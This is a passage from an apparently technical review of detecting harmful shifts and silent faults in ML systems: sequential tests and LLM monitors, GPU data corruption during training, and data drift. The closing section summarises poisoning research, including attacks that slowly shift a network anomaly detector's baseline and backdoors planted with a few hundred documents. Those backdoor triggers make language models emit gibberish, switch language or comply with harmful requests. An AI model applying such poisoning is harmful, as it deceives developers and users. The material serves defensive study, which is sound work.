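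They also tested a small image classifier on handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points and 50 runs for each kind of distortion. Of these, only shifting the digits sideways consistently raised the alarm, although it looks the least harmful to a person. Five retrained networks gave the same result. In another test, a classifier produced a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the researchers tolerated a 5-point fall in how often the set contained the right label. Only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently raised the alarm.

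The running error rate is slow to reveal gradual or late faults because old healthy data dilutes new errors. If a model works normally for 10,000 items and its error rate then rises by 6 points, the running rate takes another 50,000 items to exceed a tolerance of 5 points, even if the operator knows every error rate exactly. If the error rate climbs steadily from the start, the running rate shows only half of the current increase.

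Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy from Lorden that starts a new test at every item and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change detector to harmful shifts and finds that its expected delay is shorter when the expected loss has risen more.

#### Monitoring language models with few true labels

Human labels are often too expensive to collect for every answer. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few of them with many labels from another model. Their estimate of the error rate is

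(error rate by synthetic labels on unlabelled items) + (true error rate − error rate by synthetic labels, both on labelled items)

The second part corrects the labelling model's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if that model is poor. A better labelling model makes the estimate less noisy.

In one test, a small question-answering model received harder questions from step 200 on. Each step provided 1 true label and 15 unlabelled items. The running error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method that used only the true labels raised one at step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the average alarm came at about step 450.

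On images with slowly increasing noise, the true error rate passed the limit at step 600. The method that combined true and synthetic labels raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method with only true labels did so at about step 800. A method without true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. Adding synthetic labels therefore shortened the delay from about 200 steps to about 160. A stricter allowance for false alarms than the generous 25% used here would lengthen these delays.

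Other monitors check a language model's work while it is in progress. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, by Sadhuka and colleagues, in which a verifier scores each step of a task. The evidence of failure is the probability of the scores so far if the task will fail, divided by their probability if it will succeed. This ratio would be an exact e-process if both probabilities were known. In practice they are estimated from past tasks, so the guarantee holds only with high probability over the choice of those tasks.

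Li's e-process for language model judges needs no such estimate. It uses bets to test whether the judge has become more lenient or harsher since the start, compared with fixed human labels. The stake depends on past scores, so it adapts to the size of the change. Testing five qualities in two directions makes ten tests, so a total false alarm rate of 10% gives a threshold of 10/0.1 = 100.

After an artificial change of 0.25 in the scores of assistant answers, the median detection delay was 120 items (about 24 anchor scores, at one for every five items), compared with 295 items (about 59 anchor scores) for the Page–Hinkley chart. The mild change of judge took 498 items (about 100 anchor scores) to detect. When Li used 50 anchor items instead of 200 and rescored one every 20 items, the detection rate for the mild change fell to 7%.

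A test that needs fewer assumptions therefore isn't always slower than a classical chart. But in Li's experiments, every change came after only 60 anchor scores. The stake depends on the average of past scores, so a long healthy period before a change might slow the detector's response, and Li didn't test that.

### Conformal martingales

Sometimes nobody can name a tolerable error rate in advance, or a fixed baseline doesn't suit the system. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of deployed AI agents that learn or drift. In these cases, conformal martingales can instead test the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

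The monitor gives each item a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's error on it. It then calculates p, the share of items so far that are at least as strange, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. To bet that strange items will appear, the monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each item. This factor exceeds 1 whenever p is below one half, but averages 1 if the data are exchangeable. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely.

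The martingales can miss gradual corruption because they compare new items with earlier ones, so their baseline moves with the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a classifier while one class became more common by 5 percentage points every 75 items, in a harmless version (from 10% to 45%) and a harmful one (from 50% to 85%). The martingales behaved similarly in both and often missed the drift. They detected it consistently only when the share jumped by 20 points every 150 items. If the data had already shifted before the first item, the martingales detected nothing, because consistently bad data are exchangeable too. Even after a real change, the evidence can shrink again as the new data become part of the baseline.

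*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, alarms about harmless changes. Its method weights earlier items to match the new mix of inputs. If young patients become twice as common in a hospital's data, for instance, earlier scores from young patients count twice as much. The weighted p is then uniform again, unless the right answers have changed or the new inputs differ too much from the old ones for the weights to work. A second martingale checks only the inputs. When it raises an alarm, the system starts estimating weights. It also helps to find the cause of a main alarm, because if the inputs look unchanged, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed.

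Prinster and colleagues measured delays by changing that relation in three public datasets. They compared their method with Podkopaev and Ramdas's error tracking, with the tolerance set to zero. Each figure in the table is an average over 200 runs, with a false alarm probability of at most 1%.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Error tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 items | 537 items |
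| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Most of this advantage disappeared when both methods restarted continually and had the same average run length of 20,000. The delays were 102 items against 111 for medical spending, 156 against 154 for bike rentals, and 143 against 193 for superconductors. Restarting seems to matter more than the choice between the two kinds of evidence, at least for lasting changes like these. The comparison doesn't contradict the poor results on slow drift, because it measured something else.

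Adapting to mild changes can also hide corruption. In a test on photographs, Prinster and colleagues brightened some of the images. The ordinary martingale soon raised an alarm at the lowest level of brightening. The weighted one raised no alarm at that level, or when they brightened 60% of the images to a medium level. It raised one only when they brightened 70% to the highest level. A later alarm is sensible if the model still performs well, but an engineer checking for a failing camera would want the earlier one.

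### Missing labels, dependence and bad bets

These guarantees limit false alarms, but the test can still miss faults, and some common problems can make it miss them.

Late labels are the easiest problem to handle. If labels take 30 days to arrive, the alarm comes about 30 days later but remains valid. Labels missing at random do little harm beyond slowing the test. Missing labels do much more harm if wrong items are less likely to be labeled than correct ones. Suppose reviewers skip half of the wrong items because those are harder to judge, but none of the correct ones. A true error rate of 2% looks like 1.0%, and the bettor in the audit never makes a profit.

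Dependence between items can cause false alarms as well as missed faults. The audit's guarantee holds only if the chance of an error on the next item is at most 1%, whatever came before. If errors always come in pairs, this condition fails right after the first error of each pair, even if the overall rate is exactly 1%. The bettor then quadruples her money at each pair, and her chance of reaching $20 rises from about 4% to about 18%. The auditors can avoid this problem by drawing items in random order or by treating each group of related items as a single bet.

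Conformal martingales have a similar weakness. The first four versions of *WATCH* claimed that its weighted p-values were independent, but left out a condition that the proof needs. The fifth version adds the condition that a new item may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample to the original claim with three observations. They say that the correction doesn't affect their experiments, whose hypothesis already satisfies the condition. But monitoring data in which each hour resembles the one before would violate the condition.

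With a badly chosen bet, a test can remain valid but fail to detect corruption. In the audit, one error doubles the bettor's wealth, and about 68 correct items cancel that gain. Her wealth therefore tends to grow only if more than 1.44% of the items are wrong. If the true rate is 1.3%, which is above the tolerance, she will probably lose nearly all her wealth and never raise an alarm.

The solution is to divide the stake among several bets. An average of e-processes is still an e-process, and Shin and colleagues prove the same for e-detectors. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, notes that the number of bets needed depends on the alarm threshold and on the gap between the healthy and faulty distributions. If the bettor puts 50 cents on a rate of 2% and 50 cents on 1.3%, detecting a true rate of 2% takes at most about 940 items at the expected growth rate, instead of 765.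 But she can also detect a rate of 1.3%, in about 8,900 items. Even with her whole dollar on 1.3%, she would need about 7,200, because such a small excess produces very little evidence per item.

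## Hardware faults during training

A defective chip can corrupt a training run without changing any score or error rate that developers monitor. Memory has some protection from error-correcting codes, which store extra bits with the data and can usually correct one flipped bit and detect two. The circuits that multiply and add have fewer built-in checks, so if one of them returns 54 instead of 50, the program continues with the wrong value.

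*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs, the chips most developers use to train language models, from ByteDance's clusters. Their clock speeds, temperatures and error counters looked the same as those of healthy GPUs. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy computation slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU starts making errors, its error rate typically rises gradually.

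The errors are also intermittent. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran the same small training job 50 times on a faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰. The GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity instead. When they rescaled the inputs, the errors appeared only in certain ranges of values.

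### From one chip to every copy of the model

In a large run, many workers each hold a copy of the model and compute a gradient from different training items. They then average their gradients and all apply the same update. If one worker's gradient is off by e, averaging over 1,000 workers shrinks the error to e/1,000 but also spreads it to every copy. An error of 10²⁰ would still be 10¹⁷ after averaging. Comparing the copies afterwards doesn't reveal the error, because every copy has the same one.

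The error then persists in the optimizer. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, commonly set to retain 90% of the old average at each step and add 10% of the new gradient. A single gradient error of e therefore shifts the average by 0.1e at first, 0.09e at the next step, and so on, and these shifts sum to e.

Most developers limit the damage from extreme gradients by clipping. If the gradient's norm (its overall length) exceeds a limit, the program scales the whole gradient down to that limit. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that if a fault makes the norm infinite, clipping sets every gradient to zero, because the scaling factor is the limit divided by infinity. In a large run, all the workers' computation for that step would be lost.

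### How often chips fail silently

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) cites two early figures. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption, or roughly one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Google estimated that silent data corruption affected Gemini's training every week or two. Meta's figure counts only faults that stopped the run and that engineers traced to their cause.

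More recently, Lei and colleagues used a detector inside ByteDance's training jobs and found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a NaN (not a number) loss. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second as engineers removed the faulty GPUs. Other checks found another faulty GPU that the detector had missed, and there may be more that nobody has found.

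### Fifteen faulty nodes

Ma and colleagues experimented on real defective hardware. A cloud company lent them 15 nodes (servers with several chips each) that had failed its tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each one with a healthy node and trained identical models on both. A compiler fixed the order of all operations so that healthy nodes produced identical results, bit for bit, and any difference had to come from a fault rather than rounding.

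The researchers measured the faults at three levels. To study single computations, they overwrote the faulty node's result with the healthy one after each block of the model, so that no error could reach the next block. To study single training steps, they let errors spread within a step and then restored the correct weights. To study whole training runs, they left the errors uncorrected.

At the first level, error rates varied widely between nodes. On the worst node, 2.9% of the values from the attention blocks were wrong in the forward pass (the calculation of the model's output). Another node made errors in only one type of computation, at a rate of about one value in 135 trillion, and three nodes made no errors in this set-up. Faults tended to come in bursts, and some wrong values were off by more than 100 times the correct value.

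The gradients were much less affected. The largest error in any single step was 5.1% of the norm of the correct gradient, and on 12 of the 15 nodes the error stayed below 2%.

Over whole training runs, the loss was nearly identical on faulty and healthy nodes, but their weights drifted apart. One faulty node matched its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps, then began to drift quickly. Most nodes drifted at similar rates, although some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that a fault only starts the divergence and that training amplifies it. When errors grow this way, the size of the first error matters less than the growth factor.

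They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks. On one of them, CosmosQA, the loss spiked on three of the faulty nodes. Two of these runs recovered. The third ended with an accuracy of zero, compared with 90.8% on the healthy node, apparently because its spike came near the end of training. The same node produced normal models on other tasks.

These results may overstate the danger because the whole model ran on a single faulty node, whereas in a large run healthy workers would dilute the errors. They may also understate it, because the measurements required extra communication, which left the chips less busy and reduced the number of faults. For example, one node rarely made errors when the researchers checked every block, but made them at every step when they checked only once per step.

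### Comparing results with a trusted copy

The simplest way to detect hardware faults is to compare a node's output with stored correct results. An operator runs a fixed training job on trusted hardware, saves the outputs, and later runs the same job on each node. If the computation is deterministic, even a one-bit difference means something is wrong.

The stored job is a fixed baseline, so it doesn't drift with the hardware. However, it tests only the calculations it contains, and only when it runs. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed their defective GPUs and found error rates from 100% of replays down to one in 100 million. No test of reasonable length will catch the rarest of these faults. In a trial by Lei and colleagues, the vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected only two of eight faulty machines. These machines were a hard sample because all eight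 had passed strict tests before entering service.

Duplicate computation checks the training work itself. Ma and colleagues propose adding a spare worker that repeats a different worker's calculation at each step and compares the gradients. With 1,000 workers, this needs only 0.1% more hardware, but it checks each worker only once every 1,000 steps. If a chip makes errors on 1% of its steps, catching it will take about 100,000 steps on average.

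Zheng and colleagues duplicate the work only after a suspicious sign such as a spike in the loss. Their system, SDCHunter, returns to a saved checkpoint, splits the workers into two halves and gives both the same data. It compares short fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. If the fingerprints differ, a third copy shows which half is wrong. The system added less than 4% to training time in tests and has found 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance.

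In a test on confirmed defective GPUs, monitoring the loss and the gradient norm revealed only 25% of them. A search for hardware faults that starts only after a visible anomaly will therefore miss many faults that gradually corrupt training.

#### Checksums

A checksum can test a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a chip multiplies the row (3, 4) by a matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct result is (43, 50), whose entries add up to 93. The rows of the matrix add up to 11 and 15, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 is also 93. If the chip returns 54 instead of 50, the entries add up to 97 and the two totals no longer match. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion products, but the check takes only a million.

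Rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on healthy chips. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty nodes and couldn't detect the faults reliably. Lei and colleagues blame the 16-bit format of the results, whose rounding errors can hide a real fault. Their system, AEGIS, adds up the 32-bit values that the chip holds before it rounds them. When they injected faults about as large as the usual 32-bit checksum difference, the 32-bit check caught nearly all of them, while the 16-bit check caught almost none. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest instead that the faults in Ma and colleagues' nodes lay outside the matrix multiplication units, though both explanations could be true.

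AEGIS also compares the results of calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and recompute them when they need them for the gradients. AEGIS fingerprints both versions, and a mismatch reveals a fault. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents. Checksums and outlier warnings found the other six, although AEGIS applied checksums to only a sample of operations to save time. If a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS repeats the calculation while the chip would otherwise be idle, and reports a fault only if the results differ. In production, these checks together slowed training by 0.86%.

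### Watching the size of the updates

Altenbernd and colleagues look for faults in their effect on the weights. At each step t, their monitor calculates the root-mean-square update for each group of weights and takes the largest, R_t. It raises an alarm when

|R_t − R_{t−1}| > μ / (α√ΔG_t)

where μ is the average change in R during the warm-up phase, ΔG_t is the rise in the gradient norm since the last step, and α sets the sensitivity. With α = 0.05 and a rise of 1 in the gradient norm, the change in R must exceed 20 times its average. With a rise of 100, twice the average is enough. An infinite or undefined norm always raises an alarm. The program then recomputes the step. If the result is different, the first one was probably corrupt, and the program uses the second.

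They tested this by flipping bits during matrix multiplications about once every 100 steps, with each fault lasting one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, a model with 60 million parameters had an evaluation loss of 3.50 without faults, 3.61 with faults, and 3.50 with faults when the monitor and recomputation were used. Models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The monitor took about 1% of the training time.

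The test was somewhat favourable because the researchers switched the faults off during recomputation. If a chip made the same mistake twice, the two results would match and the original would appear correct. The monitor also compares each step only with the one before, so, like other rolling baselines, it misses small, constant errors. If the gradient norm doesn't rise, the threshold is infinite, so the monitor doesn't report even a large change in R.

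### TrainSDC

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) first tested which faults do lasting damage by flipping bits in different parts of two small models. They compared the largest rise in the loss with the rise that remained at the end, and the two measures ranked the faults differently. Most faults in the forward pass caused a spike that later training smoothed out. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much attention one token pays to another, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end.

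Their system has three parts:

- It computes the queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints of the results.
- At several layers, it measures how much the layer changes the size of the numbers that pass through it. If one worker differs too much from the median of the others, the program discards the step and repeats it.
- It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before calculating the gradients, and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update.

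The third part scales the gradients, which reduces the damage from bit flips but does not detect them. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has a 0 in an exponent bit that multiplies the number by 65,536 if it flips to 1. After scaling, that bit is a 1, so flipping it divides the number by 65,536. A gradient that is much too small does far less harm than one that is much too large. A flip in the highest exponent bit is still dangerous, because that bit is 0 for every number below 2.

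On a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama and a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the two detectors raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. With a single alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 290, but a false alarm only requires repeating one step. The system slowed training by 1.65% on Llama and 6.76% on Qwen.

Recall for faults in the forward pass depended on how many numbers each fault changed:

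| Numbers changed | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

The system caught every fault in the queries and keys, whatever its size. More than half of the faults it missed at the largest size were in the attention scores and weights, which the chip calculates from the queries and keys after the duplicate check.

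Xia and colleagues also ran the update-size monitor on the same faults. With 10 changed numbers, it removed less than half of the damage to the final loss. With 100,000, it did much better and rescued runs that otherwise ended in infinite or undefined values. They measured its overhead at 11–12%, far above the 1% that Altenbernd and colleagues report. These results come from the inventors of a rival method, who used their own implementation of the monitor.

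### Do the missed small faults matter?

In TrainSDC's experiments, small forward faults hardly affected the final loss. When each fault changed 10 numbers, unprotected training ended with a loss 0.017 higher than fault-free training on Llama and 0.023 higher on Qwen. Gradient scaling alone removed 98% and 95% of that increase, so most of the damage came from faults in the gradient calculation. The full system missed more than half of the small forward faults, but the final loss was within 0.0001 of a run without faults. The most likely next token still differed in 0.9% of cases, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

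The faults were also far more frequent than real ones, with 813 in about as many steps. If training can withstand that many, it can presumably withstand a few isolated faults of the same kind. Altenbernd and colleagues found that evaluation loss after 1,000 steps was 4.77 with faults in one step out of ten, 4.33 with one in 100, and 4.30 with one in 1,000, the same as with no faults. But the runs at the lowest rate had only about one fault each, so we can't infer from them what a hundred such faults would do over 100,000 steps.

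Faults can nevertheless have a lasting effect on the weights, which moved away from those of the fault-free run in every kernel that Altenbernd and colleagues tested, even when the loss didn't change. The real faulty nodes showed the same drift. Different weights aren't necessarily worse, though, since two healthy runs that see the data in a different order also diverge. On CosmosQA, such runs disagreed on 6.7% of the answers, and Ma and colleagues found that faults generally caused no more disagreement than a change of order did, except in one model that failed completely.

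A normal loss curve is weak evidence that a run is healthy. Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a model's calculations by 1% or 10% during training. The loss differed from that of an unmodified run by less than 5% at first, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which used real faulty hardware, found that the damage from a fault correlates strongly with how stable the training is. A fault that does little harm to a small, stable model could still cause a larger model's training to fail.

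The argument for ignoring small faults is weakest when a chip repeatedly errs in the same direction. Both 2026 injection studies used artificial faults and models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. The "small" faults in TrainSDC were few in number, but each flipped four random bits of a 16-bit value. They also didn't recur on the next calculation. In production, by contrast, Lei and colleagues could reproduce every confirmed incident on the same GPU, and one of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined made errors of less than 0.001. Nobody has yet measured how a bias of that size affects a large model over a full training run.

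## Slow changes and planted errors in training data

Companies that retrain a model every day can check each day's data before they train on it. A basic check compares every value with a schema, which lists the allowed types and ranges. This check rejects an age of −5 but accepts an age of 54 that should have been 45. To find errors like that, engineers have to look at whole columns.

Shankar and colleagues built a system for this at Meta. For each day and each column, it stores six statistics: the share of non-empty values, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share of the most common value, and the distance between that day's distribution and the previous day's. Comparing Monday only with Sunday would raise an alarm every week, so the system compares each statistic with the past seven days:

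z = (today's value − seven-day mean) / (seven-day standard deviation)

A method called GATE then groups columns that usually move together and averages the size of their z-scores. It compares these averages with those of the most similar earlier days, leaving out days with known failures, and raises an alarm if the difference is unusually large.

### Why thousands of columns cause false alarms

The researchers tested GATE on two Instagram datasets from the summer of 2022, each with at least 20,000 columns. If the values in 20,000 healthy columns are normally distributed with known means and standard deviations, a limit of three standard deviations flags 0.27% of them, or 54 a day. But a standard deviation estimated from only seven days is often too small, so about 3% of healthy values exceed the limit, causing roughly 600 false alarms a day for each statistic.

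Correlated columns make the number of alarms hard to interpret. At Meta, separate columns might record whether a user watched a video for one, two or five seconds. Suppose the 20,000 columns consist of 200 groups of 100 identical columns. Even with exact baselines, 58% of healthy days would have no alarms and each of the others would have at least 100. GATE treats each group as one signal, so it counts a chance fluctuation in a group once instead of 100 times.

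At 90% recall, GATE's precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method (2.9 times on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second). These figures come from only about 30 days per dataset. In the first dataset, about five days counted as failures under the strictest definition, so missing one would have cut recall to 80%. In the second, 44% to 59% of days counted as failures, depending on the definition, so an alarm every day would have been right about half the time.

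The grouping also helped engineers find causes. In one case, a model with more than 10,000 columns had performed badly for several days, and most columns had at least one unusual statistic. The column names in the most anomalous group showed that the problem involved sound.

None of this is evidence that GATE detects gradual corruption, and its rolling baseline is poorly suited to detecting it. If a column's mean rises by exactly d every day, today's value is 4d above the seven-day mean. But the past seven values also rise by d each day, so their standard deviation is 2.16d. The z-score is therefore 1.85 whatever the size of d, and it never reaches three.

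The stored summaries are small enough for engineers to keep them all. Six statistics for 20,000 columns come to 120,000 numbers a day, or about 350 megabytes a year, while a single day of Meta's raw data can take up several petabytes. Engineers can therefore compare this week with the same week last year, a better comparison that also removes most seasonal differences. This will set off alarms about harmless growth, such as a rising total number of views, and about slow changes in the mix, such as more model-written text, so someone has to decide which alarms matter.

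### Tests for small, widespread shifts

Summary statistics can miss a change in the shape of a distribution. Statistical tests compare the old and new distributions directly, often through the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of values below each point. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets, compares several tests:

| Test | What it measures | Best suited to | Weakness |
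|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Largest gap between the cumulative distributions | A shift in the bulk of the values | Less sensitive to the extremes |
| Cramér–von Mises | Sum of the squared gaps | Slow, widespread shifts, such as an ageing sensor | Gives the extremes no extra weight |
| Mann–Whitney | Whether values in one sample tend to be larger | A shift in the median, even with outliers | Misses a change in spread alone |
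| Anderson–Darling | Squared gaps, with more weight on the extremes | Rare, extreme values | Can react to harmless noise there |

An example shows why the second test suits diffuse shifts. If the gap is 0.05 at one of ten points and zero at the rest, the largest gap is 0.05 and the sum of squares is 0.0025. If the gap is 0.05 at all ten points, the largest gap is still 0.05, but the sum of squares is ten times as large.

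At Meta, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised many false alarms. With a million rows in each sample, a gap of 0.002 between the two cumulative distributions is statistically significant, so the test can raise an alarm about a harmless change. Shankar and colleagues give a different explanation, that the test's statistic can be large when only 1% of rows are outliers, but changing 1% of the rows can move the textbook statistic by at most 0.01. The Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures the whole area between the cumulative distributions, worked best of the three distribution tests they tried. It was too slow for their largest datasets because they estimated its significance by repeated resampling.

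One of DataEval's tests limits such alarms by treating every batch as if it had at most 75 items, so it ignores shifts smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. Because DataEval compares each batch with the original training data, a fault that adds 0.1 standard deviations a month would show up after about two months.

Tests on single columns also miss changes in how columns relate to each other. One remedy is to train a classifier to distinguish old rows from new ones. If it does no better than chance on rows it hasn't trained on, it has found no difference. However, any test that uses only inputs will miss wrong labels.

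### Annotators whose standards change

Labels can change because an annotator becomes careless after months of similar work or grows stricter about borderline cases. DataEval lists changed labelling standards as one cause of drift in the relation between inputs and answers.

A team can detect this by mixing unmarked anchor items into each annotator's work. Experts decide the correct labels for these items in advance, so the team can track each annotator's error rate against a fixed baseline. Suppose an annotator labels 2,000 items a week, 100 of them anchor items, and her error rate rises from 5% to 8%. To detect the rise, a test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power needs about 380 anchor items, or nearly four weeks of work. The anchor items take up 5% of her working time, and the experts also need time to label them.

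Pooling the results of ten annotators makes it harder to detect a change in one of them. The pooled error rate rises only from 5% to 5.3%, and detecting that takes about 33,000 anchor items, or 33 weeks. But if all ten change in the same way, pooling cuts the delay to less than three days. A team should look at both the individual and the pooled results.

Anchor items need to include borderline cases as well as the clear ones that experts agree on most easily. An annotator who has become stricter will first change her mind about borderline items, so a set of easy ones would show no change. Annotators may also recognize items they have seen before, so the team needs enough items to limit repeats.

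Another method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. An annotator who labelled 400 web pages in January labels the same pages again in December, without seeing the old labels. Suppose 40 labels change. If 20 go from "reliable" to "unreliable" and 20 go the other way, she is probably just inconsistent. If 32 become "unreliable" and only 8 become "reliable", her standard has almost certainly shifted, since a split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 5,000 times. The pages are the same, so a change in the material can't explain the result. The comparison doesn't show which standard was right, or whether a new guideline caused the shift.

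### A detector retrained on altered traffic

Attackers can also exploit retraining on recent data, as with the industrial detectors mentioned earlier. An early demonstration involved a detector of unusual network traffic. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. The detector treated traffic that fitted these patterns as normal and raised an alarm when too much of the traffic didn't fit them.

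*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes a simulated attacker who planned to flood one route through a network and prepared by adding irregular traffic to it. When the network's anomaly detector retrained on this traffic, it learned to treat the extra variation as normal. On data from Abilene, a US backbone network, the detector originally missed 4% of floods. After a week in which the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%, it missed 24%.

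A slower attack worked even better. When the attacker raised the volume by 5% each week, the chance of evading detection reached 50% after three weeks. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) also tried increases as small as 1% a week. These took many more weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes a defence that replaces the variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median and is less affected by extreme values. The readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of 1.4 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If the last reading becomes 100, the standard deviation rises to 39, while the median absolute deviation stays at 1. Antidote uses this measure to look for patterns and sets its alarm threshold in a similar way.

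According to Nelson, the original detector and Antidote performed similarly on clean data. After a 10% increase in traffic, the original detector became much worse at telling floods from normal traffic, while Antidote changed only slightly. But a median is reliable only when a minority of the readings are bad. If an attacker or a faulty sensor adds 0.1 to every reading, the median also rises by 0.1.

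Whether a patient attacker can move a baseline indefinitely depends on how much of the data the attacker controls. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits for a simple detector that measures each reading's distance from a moving centre. Suppose this detector accepts readings within a distance r of its centre, and each accepted reading moves the centre 1/n of the way towards that reading. An attacker who supplies every reading can move the centre by r/n each time, so a shift of 3r takes 3n readings. If the centre is the average of all past readings, starting with n clean ones, the same shift takes about 19n readings.

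If the attacker supplies only a share p of the readings, the honest readings pull the moving centre back, and its displacement levels off at about rp/(1 − p). When p is 10%, that is only 0.11r. For this detector, limiting the attacker's share therefore limits the total damage, however long the attack lasts.

### 250 documents among hundreds of billions of tokens

A language model can learn a planted behaviour from a far smaller share of its data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

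The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens.

This doesn't prove that the required number is exactly constant. The researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so the minimum could have more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest without changing the result. But they found that with 500 documents, models of all sizes learned the behaviour at similar stages of training, which is hard to explain if the required number rises steeply with size.

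So small a share can matter mainly because the trigger is rare. Suppose a phrase appears in 250 documents out of 260 million, and gibberish follows it every time. Only about one in a million documents is poisoned, but every document containing the phrase is. Adding clean documents without the phrase lowers the poisoned share of the dataset but gives the model no examples of what should follow the phrase. By contrast, if 0.2% of the ordinary labels in the earlier example are wrong, correct labels for similar items outweigh them.

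The model still has to learn the association, which is probably why 100 documents were too few. Once the model has learned it, ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it because they don't contain the trigger. Checking the data at random doesn't help much either, since an auditor who reads 10,000 of the 260 million documents has about a 1% chance of finding any of the 250 planted ones.

Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on absolute numbers in other settings. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples for the Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

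The experiments did not test whether a behaviour planted in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the German-switching behaviour, at rates that varied between runs.

#### Later experiments

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a behaviour planted in pretraining survived the later stages of clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The behaviour almost never appeared without the trigger, and the models' other abilities didn't suffer. However, a second way of planting the behaviour worked much less well. Poisoned data also made up 0.1% of the total, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents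 are enough for a planted behaviour to survive.

Results on clean training also vary. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on poisoned data for three epochs (passes through the data), then on clean data for three more, and the planted effect remained. Developers therefore can't assume that a round of clean training will remove a fault they haven't found.

More clean data can even help an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to answer someone called Michael in German. Gemma-3-4b-it did not learn the behaviour from 15,000 poisoned examples alone. With Qwen3-8B, 1,500 poisoned examples produced the behaviour in 42% to 62% of answers at the peak of each run, however many clean examples the researchers added, up to 400,000. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data eventually weakened the effect. With 100,000 clean examples,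 500 poisoned ones were enough to produce the behaviour, but 400 were not.

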